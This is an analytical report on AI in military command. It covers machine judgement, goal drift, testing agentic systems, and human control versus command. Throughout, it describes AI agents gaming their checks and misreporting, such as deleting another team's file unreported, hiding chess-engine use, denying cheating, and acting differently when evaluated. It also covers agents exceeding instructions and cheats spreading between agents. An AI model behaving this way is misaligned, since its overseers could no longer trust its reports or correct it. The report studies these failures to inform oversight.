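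### Clausewitz's genius

James Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, draws on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*, to reach a similar conclusion. Clausewitz described war as full of fog (uncertainty) and friction (everything that makes simple things go wrong). He used the word "genius" for the qualities of mind and temperament that let a commander act well despite both.

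Johnson starts from Clausewitz's point that the enemy reacts. No war repeats an earlier one, so past patterns are an unreliable guide, and machine predictions get worse where data are scarce or someone has tampered with them. People cope through what the American military theorist John Boyd called orientation, the mixture of culture, past experience and new information through which they make sense of what they see. Soldiers usually cite Boyd's loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting to argue for speed, but Johnson uses it to argue for keeping people in command, because a machine without orientation would go through the loop quickly and understand little of what it saw.

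He grants that people's decisions in war are "far from perfect" and claims only that experience, emotion, culture and luck give them a "sporting chance". One of his examples of scarce data is nuclear war, but no living general has fought a nuclear war either. Language models have also absorbed much of the history and culture that Boyd had in mind. But they lack experience of a particular unit and a particular enemy, which may be the more important part of orientation.

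Genius is also rare. An army fills thousands of posts, mostly with ordinary officers, and still expects mission command to work. If initiative required genius, the US Army would be wrong to demand it of captains.

### The premises on paper

War demands abduction for some decisions, but much less for working out how much fuel a brigade needs or when the guns should stop firing so that helicopters can land. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who found no meaningful pattern in command decisions since the Korean War, and they conclude that machines which depend on patterns will fail at command. But staff colleges teach officers from past campaigns, which would have little point if those campaigns held no usable patterns. The premise that war demands abduction counts most against letting machines make decisions that depend on interpreting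 an unfamiliar situation, and it has little bearing on an ambulance vehicle choosing between two covered tracks.

Machine learning relies on induction in training, when a program adjusts the numbers in a neural network until its outputs fit a very large set of examples. This does not mean that the trained network can only do induction, since people also learn from examples and can reason in other ways.

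Engineers had been combining the two for some time. *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (2018) presents a system in which a neural network turns raw data into symbols and a logic program searches for an explanation that fits them. People had to supply the background knowledge, so Hunter and Bowen could fairly have replied that the abduction came from the machine's designers. That reply is much weaker against a language model, which acquires its background knowledge in training.

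The line between induction and abduction is also unclear. The survey *Logical Reasoning over Natural Language as Knowledge Representation* (2023) reports that researchers still dispute it. On one view it cites, both explain the world and they overlap, but they differ in how general the explanation is. The captain might learn the general claim "This enemy clears the cattle before he crosses" by induction. Concluding that "He has cleared the cattle because he is about to cross" is abduction, and is much easier for someone who knows the general claim.

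Military writers use the labels loosely too. Johnson defines induction as "inference from general rules", which is closer to the usual meaning of deduction. Wilcox and Metcalf say Wellington defined command as the art of deduction, but the phrase they quote from him, "guessing what was at the other side of the hill", is a good description of abduction.

Even if the two kinds of inference were entirely distinct, someone would still have to test whether a system trained on examples could learn abduction.

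### What models found in 2026

Three results from 2026 bear on whether machines have the judgement that command requires. The first concerns the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, which holds that if a function built from polynomials has an inverse close to every point, it has one overall. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved this in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that anyone can verify the counterexample extremely quickly, and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

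The second result concerns HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. It had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

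The result nearest to abduction comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. It puts an agent in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. The agent has to act, watch what changes, guess the rules and the aim, and try again. At launch, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. ARC Prize also verified a score of 100% when the model ran with surrounding software better suited to OpenAI's systems.

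Barry and Wilcox wrote in 2025 that the algorithms behind generative models "will inhibit novel recommendations in unforeseen circumstances". As a general claim about what such machines can do, this is now false. Models have found things that nobody foresaw, including a flaw that experts had spent two years looking for. The systems of November were still trained neural networks, so nothing about learning from examples prevents a machine from guessing the rules of a place it has never seen. (Such a machine can also find solutions that nobody wanted, which is a different problem for its commander.)

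### What the results leave open

In each of these cases, the answer could be checked. A mathematician can verify the counterexample, a cryptographer can test the attack, and an ARC-AGI-3 environment responds to every move. A bad guess therefore does little harm, because the model can drop it and make another. The captain gets only one guess and may never learn whether it was right. If she moves her company to the ferry and nobody crosses, she may not know whether she deterred the enemy or the enemy never intended to come.

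The tasks also had no enemy trying to deceive the model. HAWK's designers had published their scheme and couldn't change it while the model was attacking it. An enemy officer across the river, however, can move cattle just to mislead whoever is watching.

Suppose the captain considers three explanations for what she has seen. The enemy may be about to cross, farmers may be repairing the track, or the enemy may have staged it all to draw her company to the wrong place. The figures in the first two columns are invented. The third column is calculated with Bayes' rule, by multiplying the first two figures for each explanation and dividing the result by the sum of the three products.

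| Explanation | Likely beforehand | Chance of these clues if true | Likely afterwards | Afterwards, if nobody thinks of a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy is about to cross | 10% | 60% | 53% | 88% |
| Farmers are repairing the track | 85% | 1% | 7% | 12% |
| It is a decoy | 5% | 90% | 40% | not considered |

A machine can do this arithmetic perfectly. The hard parts are thinking of the decoy and judging how likely it was to begin with. A planner that considered only the first two explanations would put the probability of a crossing at 88%, when the right figure is 53%. A current language model would very likely list a decoy if asked for explanations, so the harder part now is estimating the 5% prior probability of a decoy. That figure depends on this enemy's habits and on what he knows about the machine. If he learns that the drones report missing cattle, he will move cattle more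 often.

The captain needs a clue that is hard to fake, such as the boats themselves, because the enemy can also supply more clues like the earlier ones. A machine that took this into account could go and look for boats, which would be better evidence of judgement than a high confidence percentage.

Machines that are far better than people at ordinary play have been beaten by tricks. Hunter and Bowen cite a human player who beat a leading Go program in 2023 by slowly surrounding one of its groups of stones while making distracting moves elsewhere on the board. A competent human opponent would have noticed. They also report doubts about AlphaDogfight, the 2020 contest in which an AI pilot beat a human F-16 pilot. The researchers Goldfarb and Lindsay pointed out that a simpler threat fooled the software after it had adapted to complicated ones. Both systems were much narrower than current models,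 but the enemy will probably search for weak spots in those too.

*Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making*, a review of research across several fields, warns that military adversaries may also manipulate information to exploit automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends. An enemy would then need to fool only the software, because staff would accept its mistake and pass it on.

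Size is a more practical limit. The attack on HAWK took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, while the captain might have ten minutes. The largest models run in data centres, and a small drone can reach one only by radio. The drone most needs discretion when the enemy jams that radio, but it then has only a smaller model or ordinary planning software.

### The War College exercises

Wilcox and Metcalf, who both work on these questions in the US Army, report two exercises at the War College in July 2025. Players in both used Donovan, a system from Scale AI. In the first account, Donovan ran GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in 2024, on a classified network.

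On 1 July, army strategists on their basic course had to propose American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the AI model's first recommendation. Afterwards the lead facilitator said that students had stopped addressing Taiwan in this exercise since it had faded from the news. The model hadn't raised Taiwan either, and neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the model failed because it was incapable of abductive reasoning.

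This is a strange example, because Taiwan is probably the most common association with a crisis between America and China in a language model's training data. A system that only repeated patterns should have produced it at once, so its absence looks more like a failure of induction than of abduction, or like a fault in the students' questions. The students also missed Taiwan, but their omission does not show that army strategists are incapable of abduction.

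The exercise on 18 July was a game about the Pacific for officers on a course for theatre army staffs. The organisers at first discouraged one team from using AI because of what had happened in earlier experiments. When they allowed it during an early phase, the team immediately asked the AI system Donovan for a solution. Its plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team realised this thirty minutes into play, but one member still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

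That is better evidence, though of a different problem. Checking a plan against available resources takes arithmetic and attention, so the model's failure to do it has little to do with abduction. The people were then slow to correct a plan they knew was flawed. Wilcox and Metcalf describe related weaknesses in an earlier exercise with staff officers, where the language models could not reliably calculate, reason about geography, or remember anything beyond the text they could take in at once.

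They fairly call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". Each exercise was a single event, and they describe no comparison between matched teams with and without the software. They also acknowledge that the technology has since advanced. GPT-4o is several generations older than the models that attacked HAWK and solved ARC-AGI-3, so we can infer little from its arithmetic failures about how a staff would fare with a 2026 model. The officer's deference to the machine is a more lasting concern, since a better model would give him more reason to defer.

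The US Army War College has since produced evidence to the contrary. In a pilot called MilBench, its Center for Strategic Leadership gave commercial AI models the oral examination the college uses to assess its own students. The college reports that no faculty member failed any of the models. Small Wars Journal (2026) calls this "a floor, not a ceiling", and says the models have shown intelligence while wisdom remains human. It defines wisdom as using judgement gained from experience to weigh values that have no common measure.

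The college relies on an oral examination to judge colonels, even though the examination tests how well someone talks about decisions more than how well they make them. If it can't detect wisdom in a machine, it presumably can't detect it in a colonel either, so the army must be finding out some other way which officers are wise.

### How well officers do

Anyone who argues that machines lack the judgement command requires has to say how much of it people have. Heller (2023) argues that nearly all critics of autonomous weapons imagine a soldier who "perceives the world accurately, understands rationally". He was writing about the decision to use lethal force, but people often assume the same kind of soldier when they argue about command. Yet at Remagen, the first three officers to see the bridge all wanted artillery fire on it, and no one recognised its value until a general did.

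In September 2025, a US Air Force experiment called DASH 3 compared American, British and Canadian personnel with a set of AI tools at producing courses of action, which are outline plans for reaching a commander's aim. Some problems were routine, like planning an airstrike, and others were obscure, like protecting a disabled navy ship as it drifted. The people took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force account, the tools could generate plans in under a minute, and the best of the tools reached 97%.

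The gap between the AI tools and the human planners is smaller than it looks. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, listed the reasons in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training, put them under stress and gave them an hour. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, including the commander's intent, and under pressure the people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company behind the best tool had reworked all the spreadsheets and text beforehand so that its software could read them.

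The published figures also compare the best tool with typical human performance. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best team, or the typical tool with the typical team. The tools vary a good deal. In DASH 2, an earlier experiment in the series, algorithms produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but some of the plans would not have worked (Breaking Defense, 2025).

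Even so, the problems in DASH 3 were new to both sides and the people did badly, which is some evidence against the view that people have the advantage when a problem is unfamiliar. But the experiment covered only one of the 13 steps the Air Force counts in making an executable plan, and neither account describes any attempt to deceive the tools. It shows a machine doing well when it receives true facts that someone has already cleaned up.

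Novices may gain the most from such help. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026) describes a November 2025 exercise in which AI led inexperienced planners to apply doctrine more deeply. Steve Gerras and Andrew Hill go much further, arguing that military AI will come to make better decisions than even the most experienced commanders. DASH 3 gives their claim some support for planning on paper but hardly any for close combat.

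Ray Ramos, a former Ranger platoon leader, thinks people remain necessary in close combat. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. His platoon had been fighting for twenty hours, and radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his men and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his sight.

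Ramos reasoned from clues to the best explanation, as Hunter and Bowen say a commander must, but the explanation was wrong. Most officers and most machines would probably have made the same decision on those reports. Three sources agreed, but they may not have been independent, since soldiers who have just heard that the enemy is closing in are more likely to see an enemy in any movement. Software with accurate positions for every friendly platoon might have prevented the mistake without any judgement, by comparing two points on a map.

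Ramos accepts that AI might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but he objects to letting it decide. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but not in a city street. A child crouching by the road there could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He argues that a soldier infers intent from the context, while a computer compares patterns of pixels and does not judge.

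Describing how a machine works doesn't settle what it can do. One could describe a soldier's brain as cells exchanging electrical signals, and that wouldn't show that soldiers can't judge. His point about the street is much stronger, because the clues are few, the choice takes seconds, and a mistake kills a child. None of the 2026 results comes from a setting like that. To find out who does better, somebody would have to show soldiers and machines the same street scenes, some staged to mislead, and count the errors of both.

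Ramos's arrangement, in which software raises contradictions and a person decides, requires only that people and machines make different mistakes, so that each can catch some of the other's. It could work even if machines had judgement. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, describes AI in command systems as redistributing thinking across a network of people and machines. Such a network can perform worse than its parts. The team in the Pacific game had a person in charge, yet one member sided with the machine even though the plan in front of them was flawed. On the ridge in 2009, the software would have had to contradict the intercepts, the snipers and the machine-gunners, and Ramos would have had to believe it over all of them.

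## Telling initiative from disobedience in a machine

The captain at the river shows initiative when she leaves the wrecked bridge and goes to the ferry, because she changes the means but keeps the purpose. If she instead takes her company to burn an unguarded fuel depot on the east bank because she thinks this will hurt the enemy more, she replaces her commander's purpose with her own. That is disobedience even if the depot burns and the general is pleased. If she pursues the reserves as they march away because she honestly believes the brigade commander wants them destroyed, she has misunderstood the purpose, and an army would probably brief her better rather than court-martial her.

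A map of where an officer's company went may not show whether she was using initiative or disobeying orders. Her superiors tell the difference by talking to her, and they know from long experience what an officer in her position was probably thinking. They have much less evidence about why a machine acted as it did.

### One new priority, two possible causes

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that passes a commander's priorities down through several levels of headquarters and reorders them as the campaign develops. It may reorder them because of fresh intelligence, as it was designed to, or because it has misread the commander's intent. The new list can be the same in both cases.

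For example, a division has one company of bridging engineers and two brigades that want it. The general intends to take a town by noon and keep the northern road open for supplies. At 0940 the system moves the engineers from the northern brigade to the southern one, which is closer to the town. It may have done this because a scout reported that the bridge on the northern road is intact, so the engineers aren't needed there. Or it may have treated the noon deadline as the general's whole intent and disregarded the road. The general can't tell which from her screen, because it shows the same line in both cases.

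Systems at lower levels then act on that line, so trucks, guns and drones go south too. By ten o'clock the plans of three headquarters agree, and an officer who checks them for consistency finds nothing wrong. Richard and colleagues add that nobody chose to give the system this decision right, meaning the recognised authority to make a particular kind of decision. The system acquired it by default when it began reordering priorities.

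They classify the misreading as objective drift, in which a system moves from the goal it was given to a different one. Drift is usually gradual. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal, then exposed them to competing goals or had them pursue a supporting goal for a while. All the agents tended to drift more when they had to adapt over a long task and when something in their environment pushed them away from the original goal.

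Newer agents resist such pressure better. In a simulation described in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents that had to maximise a hedge fund's profits mostly kept to that goal. But when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted its drift. A military system that inherits an older system's records would face a similar risk. *Inherited Goal Drift* also warns that an agent may mistake a supporting goal for the main one. A system told to suppress radars so that a convoy could pass might keep hunting radars after the convoy was home.

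### What testers take for granted

In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents scan intelligence and offer commanders options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues asked whether existing methods can support that promise. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions that testers make about the systems they test, all of which AI agents weaken.

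| Assumption | What testers rely on | What an agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | A sample from each type of behaviour can stand for the rest | Makes up new courses of action |
| Known inputs | Testers can specify what the system will receive | Chooses which sources to consult |
| Fixed connections | The list of tools and databases stays representative | Gains tools and helper agents in service |
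| Repeatability | Repeated trials sample one stable process | Lets small early differences grow at each step |
| Current evidence | A result holds until someone declares a change | Changes as its memory fills, with the same software |
| Stable objective | The goal stays fixed through the test | Adjusts its goals to circumstances |
| Predictable combination | Tested parts behave as expected together | Interacts with other agents in ways nobody specified |
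| Supervision | A person can understand it and step in | Works too fast, or too opaquely, to follow |

Test results, even if accurate, support a claim about the system in the field only if that system still resembles the one tested.

A stable objective matters most when a system has discretion. Testers need a fixed goal to judge whether a decision was right or wrong, but an agent with discretion is supposed to adjust its intermediate goals. Richard and colleagues found no accepted criterion for when adjustment becomes drift.

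Discretion also makes it harder to assume that a system's behaviour is bounded, because the system can choose actions that nobody listed. In one example, a system proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas and, an hour before the main attack begins, moving the unit that screens it. A tester who sorts behaviour by type would classify both as unit reassignments and might check only the harmless one.

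If a system's decisions aren't repeatable, a surprising one is weak evidence that its goal has changed. Two staffs could give the same planning system the same problem and get different plans without anyone making an error. Supervision matters because a commander can safely grant more discretion if she can take it back in time, and approval that has become routine doesn't give her that ability. The remaining four assumptions would be a problem for testers even if the agent made no decisions and only kept a map up to date.

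### Claims that testing can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support broad claims about how a whole system will behave. "It follows the commander's intent" would be such a claim. Leaving supervision aside, they propose ten narrower claims that they think testers could partly support as methods mature.

One possible claim about a system is that it is fit for a bounded mission, meaning a stated role under stated conditions. The idea comes from automated driving, where developers declare the weather, roads and speeds a car can handle. It applies imperfectly to war, because an enemy will try to create conditions the declaration left out.

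Testers can also judge the whole course of action instead of only the result. In the case of the bridging engineers, they would check whether the system had read the scout's report before it changed the priority. If it read the report afterwards, the report can't be the reason for the change. This approach also catches unlawful steps in plans that end well.

A separate checker, like the one in CommandSwarm, can enforce a rule such as "no fire mission without an officer's authorisation", but "serve the general's purpose" is too vague for a program to test.

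Finally, testers can repeat a task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory, and record how much the behaviour varies. A later change outside that range needs an explanation. The variation can be large. For seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the differences between runs of the same design.

These findings rest on public documents and about a dozen interviews. Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from how agents work and did not test any system. Classified programmes may already have dealt with some of these weaknesses.

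### Solutions the commander would have forbidden

A system can also defeat its commander's purpose by pursuing the stated goal too literally, even if it hasn't drifted. Suppose the brigade commander gives the river task to a planning agent that controls mortars, camera drones and the sluices of a captured dam upstream. She wants the enemy reserves kept on the east bank until noon. An engineer writes a test that the software passes if no camera records an enemy vehicle on the west bank before noon. The agent compares three plans.

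| Plan | Chance of passing the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sink the ferries with mortars | 80% | The reserves probably stay where they are |
| Open the sluices | 97% | A flood stops the ferries, drowns villagers and carries off the south bridge |
| Send the camera drones home | 100% | Nobody sees whether the enemy crosses |

If the agent scores plans only by the test, it sends the drones home. If the engineer forbids that, it opens the sluices. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish the two faults. The flood comes from a misspecified goal, because the test left out the villages and the bridge. Sending the camera drones home is reward hacking, which exploits a loophole in the measure of success. Neither plan breaks the order the agent received, so comparing its actions with that order would reveal no disobedience.

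A more thorough search makes such results more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that one plan in a hundred is of this kind and outscores every plan that does what the commander wants. An officer who thinks of three plans has about a 3% chance of including such a plan. Software that generates 500 has about a 99% chance, and it will pick that plan because it scores best. In general, software that searches more thoroughly needs a better account of what the commander wants.

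Current language models would usually reject both the flood and the hospital roof. Researchers have begun to measure how often the models take a forbidden shortcut anyway.

### How often agents cheat

Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the safety-testing company Gray Swan, reports how often agents do this on ordinary computer tasks. For each model, it gives the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the full range of these figures.

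| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four models with freely available weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it. A supply system could do much the same by clearing a road for one brigade's tanks and delaying another brigade's ammunition.

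The figures are imprecise (the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too wide to be chance. Even at the lowest rate, 0.8% per task, a system has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks, assuming the tasks are independent.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, meaning the agent did too much, and 6.0% as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and users may notice an uninvited action more easily than a rigged result. Still, the reports suggest that armies should be wary of applying to machines the old rule that inaction is worse than an error of judgement. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI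 AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* and the catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* also describe several incidents in 2026 in which agents exceeded their instructions.

Some apparent cheating comes from unclear orders. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra model that he was evaluating its ability to play chess, and left a chess program available to it. Astra used the program in all 20 games and never disclosed this. Hoang then told it that "your own ability" meant what it could work out by itself. In five further games it didn't use the program, and it lost. Five games is a small sample, but luck is unlikely to explain a drop from 20 out of 20 to none out of five. The ambulance vehicle's 5% limit was unclear in the same way. Astra's failure to disclose its use of the program is harder to excuse, because a subordinate who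 is unsure what an order permits should at least report what it did.

Clearer orders don't fully prevent disobedience. Kouremetis (2026) found in *Every Model Cheats* that explicit prohibitions cut cheating across 22 models from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated under the strictest wording, and in four the prohibitions sometimes increased cheating.

### How far civilian tests carry over

A commander can't read Gray Swan's 0.8% as the chance that a military system will disobey, because the scenarios involve ordinary computer work, with no enemy feeding the agent false reports. A drone may also carry a smaller model than any of those at the top of the table. The ranking of models may transfer to military use better than the rates. The UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its own tests and saw no clear trend with capability. It concluded in *Cheating behaviour in frontier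 model evaluations* that training methods largely shape the behaviour. If that is right, a model that cheats in half its civilian runs is a poor candidate for any kind of discretion.

A low rate in civilian tests is weaker evidence about military use, because military limits differ. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) argues that existing safety benchmarks miss the rules that govern military operations, and builds questions from the law of war, the rules of engagement and American ethics regulations. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on 136 military scenarios, and compliance with the law ranged from 31.0% for a small model suited to portable hardware to 92.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused more often than Opus but complied less when it answered, so refusals were a poor guide to compliance.

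Most violations in *WARBENCH* came from agents failing to identify a limit that the situation imposed, with no sign of deliberate intent. These agents resemble the captain who misunderstood, and a test for cheating wouldn't catch them. In the simulated conflicts of *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation, while Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. Both models are now old, so the numbers are out of date, but an army's choice of model still affects how its systems will treat civilians.

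### Asking for reasons

The general could ask the system why it moved the engineers. It might answer that a scout reported the northern bridge intact at 0931. She can check that the report exists, and perhaps that it is true. But she can't tell from the answer whether the report caused the move or the system found it only after she asked.

AISI's results give good grounds for doubt. Every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. When asked, the models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often presented a forbidden action as permitted, possibly because they had misunderstood. Their written reasoning while working often did not mention the cheating. In some cases they considered in that reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway.

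A second model used to judge the reasons can also be misled. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which altering the reasoning while keeping the actions the same raised the judges' false positives by up to 90%. They recommend using such judges to pick out cases that need attention, but not to certify a system.

A stated reason is still useful if people can test it. The general could require the system to name, before it acts, the fact that would reverse its decision. Her staff could then test a prediction such as "If the northern bridge is down, the engineers should stay."

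### Changing the intelligence and keeping the intent

To test it, the staff replay the morning with the same intent and the same starting memory, but change the scout's report so that the northern bridge is down. If the system was responding to the report, it should now leave the engineers in the north. If it has reduced the intent to the noon deadline, it will send them south anyway. This is the best available check because it tests the system's behavior without relying on its explanation.

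This comparison takes many replays. Suppose the engineers go south in nine of ten replays with the true report and in seven of ten with the altered one. The gap of 20 percentage points has a standard error of about 17, so it could easily be due to chance. With 200 replays of each kind and the same proportions, the standard error falls below 4 points, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The result would still be worrying, because the system sends the engineers south 70% of the time when the reason it gave is false.

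The same method can test whether memory affected a decision. The staff replay the morning without yesterday's notes, and if the decision changes, something in the notes influenced it. It is harder to identify which note did so, because few systems record where each remembered item came from.

A system can pass the test while pursuing the wrong purpose. The captain who thinks she must destroy the reserves also responds to intelligence, and while they are trying to cross, she makes the same choices as a captain who understood the intent. Their choices differ only if the reserves march away, because she chases them and the other captain stays at the river. Testers therefore need situations in which the right reading and a wrong one lead to different actions, and they can build these only for misreadings they have thought of. Efroni's method has a similar limit because it hides known loopholes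 in tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. An army could put the sluices into an exercise, but it would learn little about shortcuts nobody had imagined.

Replays also depart from reality when the altered report leads the system to query a source it didn't consult that morning, because the recording contains no reply and the staff have to invent one. Tomašev and colleagues also cite research showing that models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, so a system that behaves well in an exercise may not do so in the field.

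### Reviewing the mission afterwards

After the mission, reviewers know things that nobody knew at 0940, such as whether the bridge was intact. They can also follow the log step by step without time pressure. The logs have been reliable so far. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception. No agent in these cases effectively disabled the monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine checks could have caught all 25. This may change as models improve, and reviewers will have no log to check if the drone sinks in a river.

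A log records which reports and memories the system used, but not which ones changed its decision. Reviewers may need to replay the decision to find that out. They will also tend to judge by results. If the town falls by noon, few people will ask why the engineers went south. But a system that has dropped the supply road from its goals may do so again next week when the road matters more. To counter this, reviewers could examine a random sample of decisions, including successful ones, and judge each on what the system knew at the time.

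Review comes too late to undo a strike, and correcting one system may not protect the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Most also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. Armies teach officers by circulating accounts of what went wrong, but agents that read one another's records may copy the cheat, so reviewers would do better to remove it from the shared record and then test the neighbouring systems for it.

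## Human control and responsibility when decisions are delegated

If an autonomous military system kills the wrong people, somebody should have been able to stop it, or should at least answer for it. Campaigners and many governments have asked for meaningful human control to make sure of that. Hepworth and colleagues instead want meaningful human command, which doesn't require anyone to be able to reach the machine once it has set off.

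### Four elements of control

People began to demand meaningful human control because they feared that weapons might range over a wide area for a long time without a human supervisor. The term has no agreed definition, but Hepworth and colleagues take four common elements from earlier papers by Ekelhof and Eklund. Suppose an armed drone guards the ferry landing and can attack boats.

1. The operator is informed. She has trained with the drone, and it gives her clear and reliable information.
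2. She has a real chance to intervene. She can change its settings, switch it off or stop it attacking a particular boat, and she has time to understand the situation first.
3. The drone is predictable and reliable, and engineers have tested it extensively.
4. People are accountable for it at every stage, from design to scrapping.

Giving an operator a real chance to intervene is harder than promising one. Suppose a drone fires 20 seconds after it picks a boat as its target. Its picture takes 2 seconds to reach the operator. She needs 5 seconds to notice the alert, 10 to see that the boat is full of villagers and 2 to press the button, and her order takes 2 seconds to get back. Her order arrives after 21 seconds, too late to save the villagers, even though she is on the loop. If engineers make the drone wait 30 seconds, her order arrives 9 seconds before it fires. But if a second drone with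 the same delay sends an alert at the same moment, she can't start on it until she has dealt with the first, and her order reaches the second drone after 38 seconds, 8 seconds too late. These figures are invented, but an army could measure the real ones for any weapon it owns.

A person must be able to intervene after giving an order because circumstances can make a sound order wrong. The brigade commander may learn at half past eleven that families have taken over the ferry to escape the fighting. Her intent and bounds were right at six in the morning, but now only a person who can still reach the drone can correct them. She can't rely on the drone to notice the problem, since nothing prompts a system that has misread its purpose to stop. Testers can't yet certify that a system will follow a commander's intent, and the ability to intervene matters more when they can't be sure how it will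 behave.

### The case for command

Under meaningful human command, the machine acts on its own within the commander's intent, and people do most of their work before it leaves. Devitt first used the phrase for her advance control directives. Hepworth and colleagues criticize the alternative, meaningful human control, on two grounds. They find it paradoxical to buy autonomous machines and then hold them to a supervisor's pace, especially when they were bought to decide faster than the enemy. They also point out that war, unlike most settings for robots, includes an opponent who is trying to cut the machine's link to its supervisor, and a machine that needs constant supervision is useless once that link is cut.

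The complaint about pace applies to some machines. A ten-second delay would make a gun that shoots down missiles useless, but it would barely affect the ferry drone. Hepworth and colleagues accept that control doesn't have to mean remote steering, yet they write that it assumes "a micro-management approach". That description hardly fits an operator who vetoes one attack in a morning.

The complaint about communications conflates two failures. If the drone holds its fire when the link drops, the commander can't use it, but it isn't killing anyone against her wishes. This is still a serious military disadvantage, because an enemy with a jammer could stop every such drone along the river from firing. If the drone carries on, jamming helps the enemy less, but nobody can stop it from attacking the families on the ferry. An army has to choose which failure it would rather have, and the choice will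 differ between an ambulance and a bomber.

The two ideas agree on more than their names suggest.

| Element | Meaningful human control | Meaningful human command |
|---|---|---|
| Informed person | Operator knows what the machine is doing | Commander knows the machine well enough to brief it |
| Chance to intervene | Throughout the mission | When setting intent, and when the machine reports |
| Predictable, tested system | Yes | Tested, but nobody expects to predict every act |
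| Accountability | Centres on people who could intervene | Rests on the unit as a whole |

Most of the disagreement between meaningful human command and meaningful human control is about intervention. In Hepworth and colleagues' scenario, the commander's approval reached the ambulance vehicle when it was already partway through its detour. This did no harm, because she could still have turned it back. If the vehicle had fired a missile, she would have been approving something she could no longer prevent. An army could therefore sensibly use meaningful human command for routes and timing, and require meaningful human control for anything it can't undo.

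### Approval at the end of the chain

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (May 2026) that a person may have little control even with a firm veto over each attack. They call the usual assurance, that no machine may use lethal force without human approval, "as obvious as it is wrong". In their view, by the time the machine requests approval, it has already made the decisions that determine what the person can choose.

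A commander who must approve an attack can still have little control over it if the system has already narrowed her options without consulting her. Suppose a planning agent sends all its camera drones to the ferry at seven, ranks boats above trucks as targets at eight, and moves the only mortars within range of the landing at twenty to nine. At nine it requests the brigade commander's approval to attack a boat and gives her two minutes to decide. She might have preferred to block the track that leads to the landing, but no mortar can now reach it. She might suspect that the real crossing is at the south bridge, but she has no pictures of the bridge.

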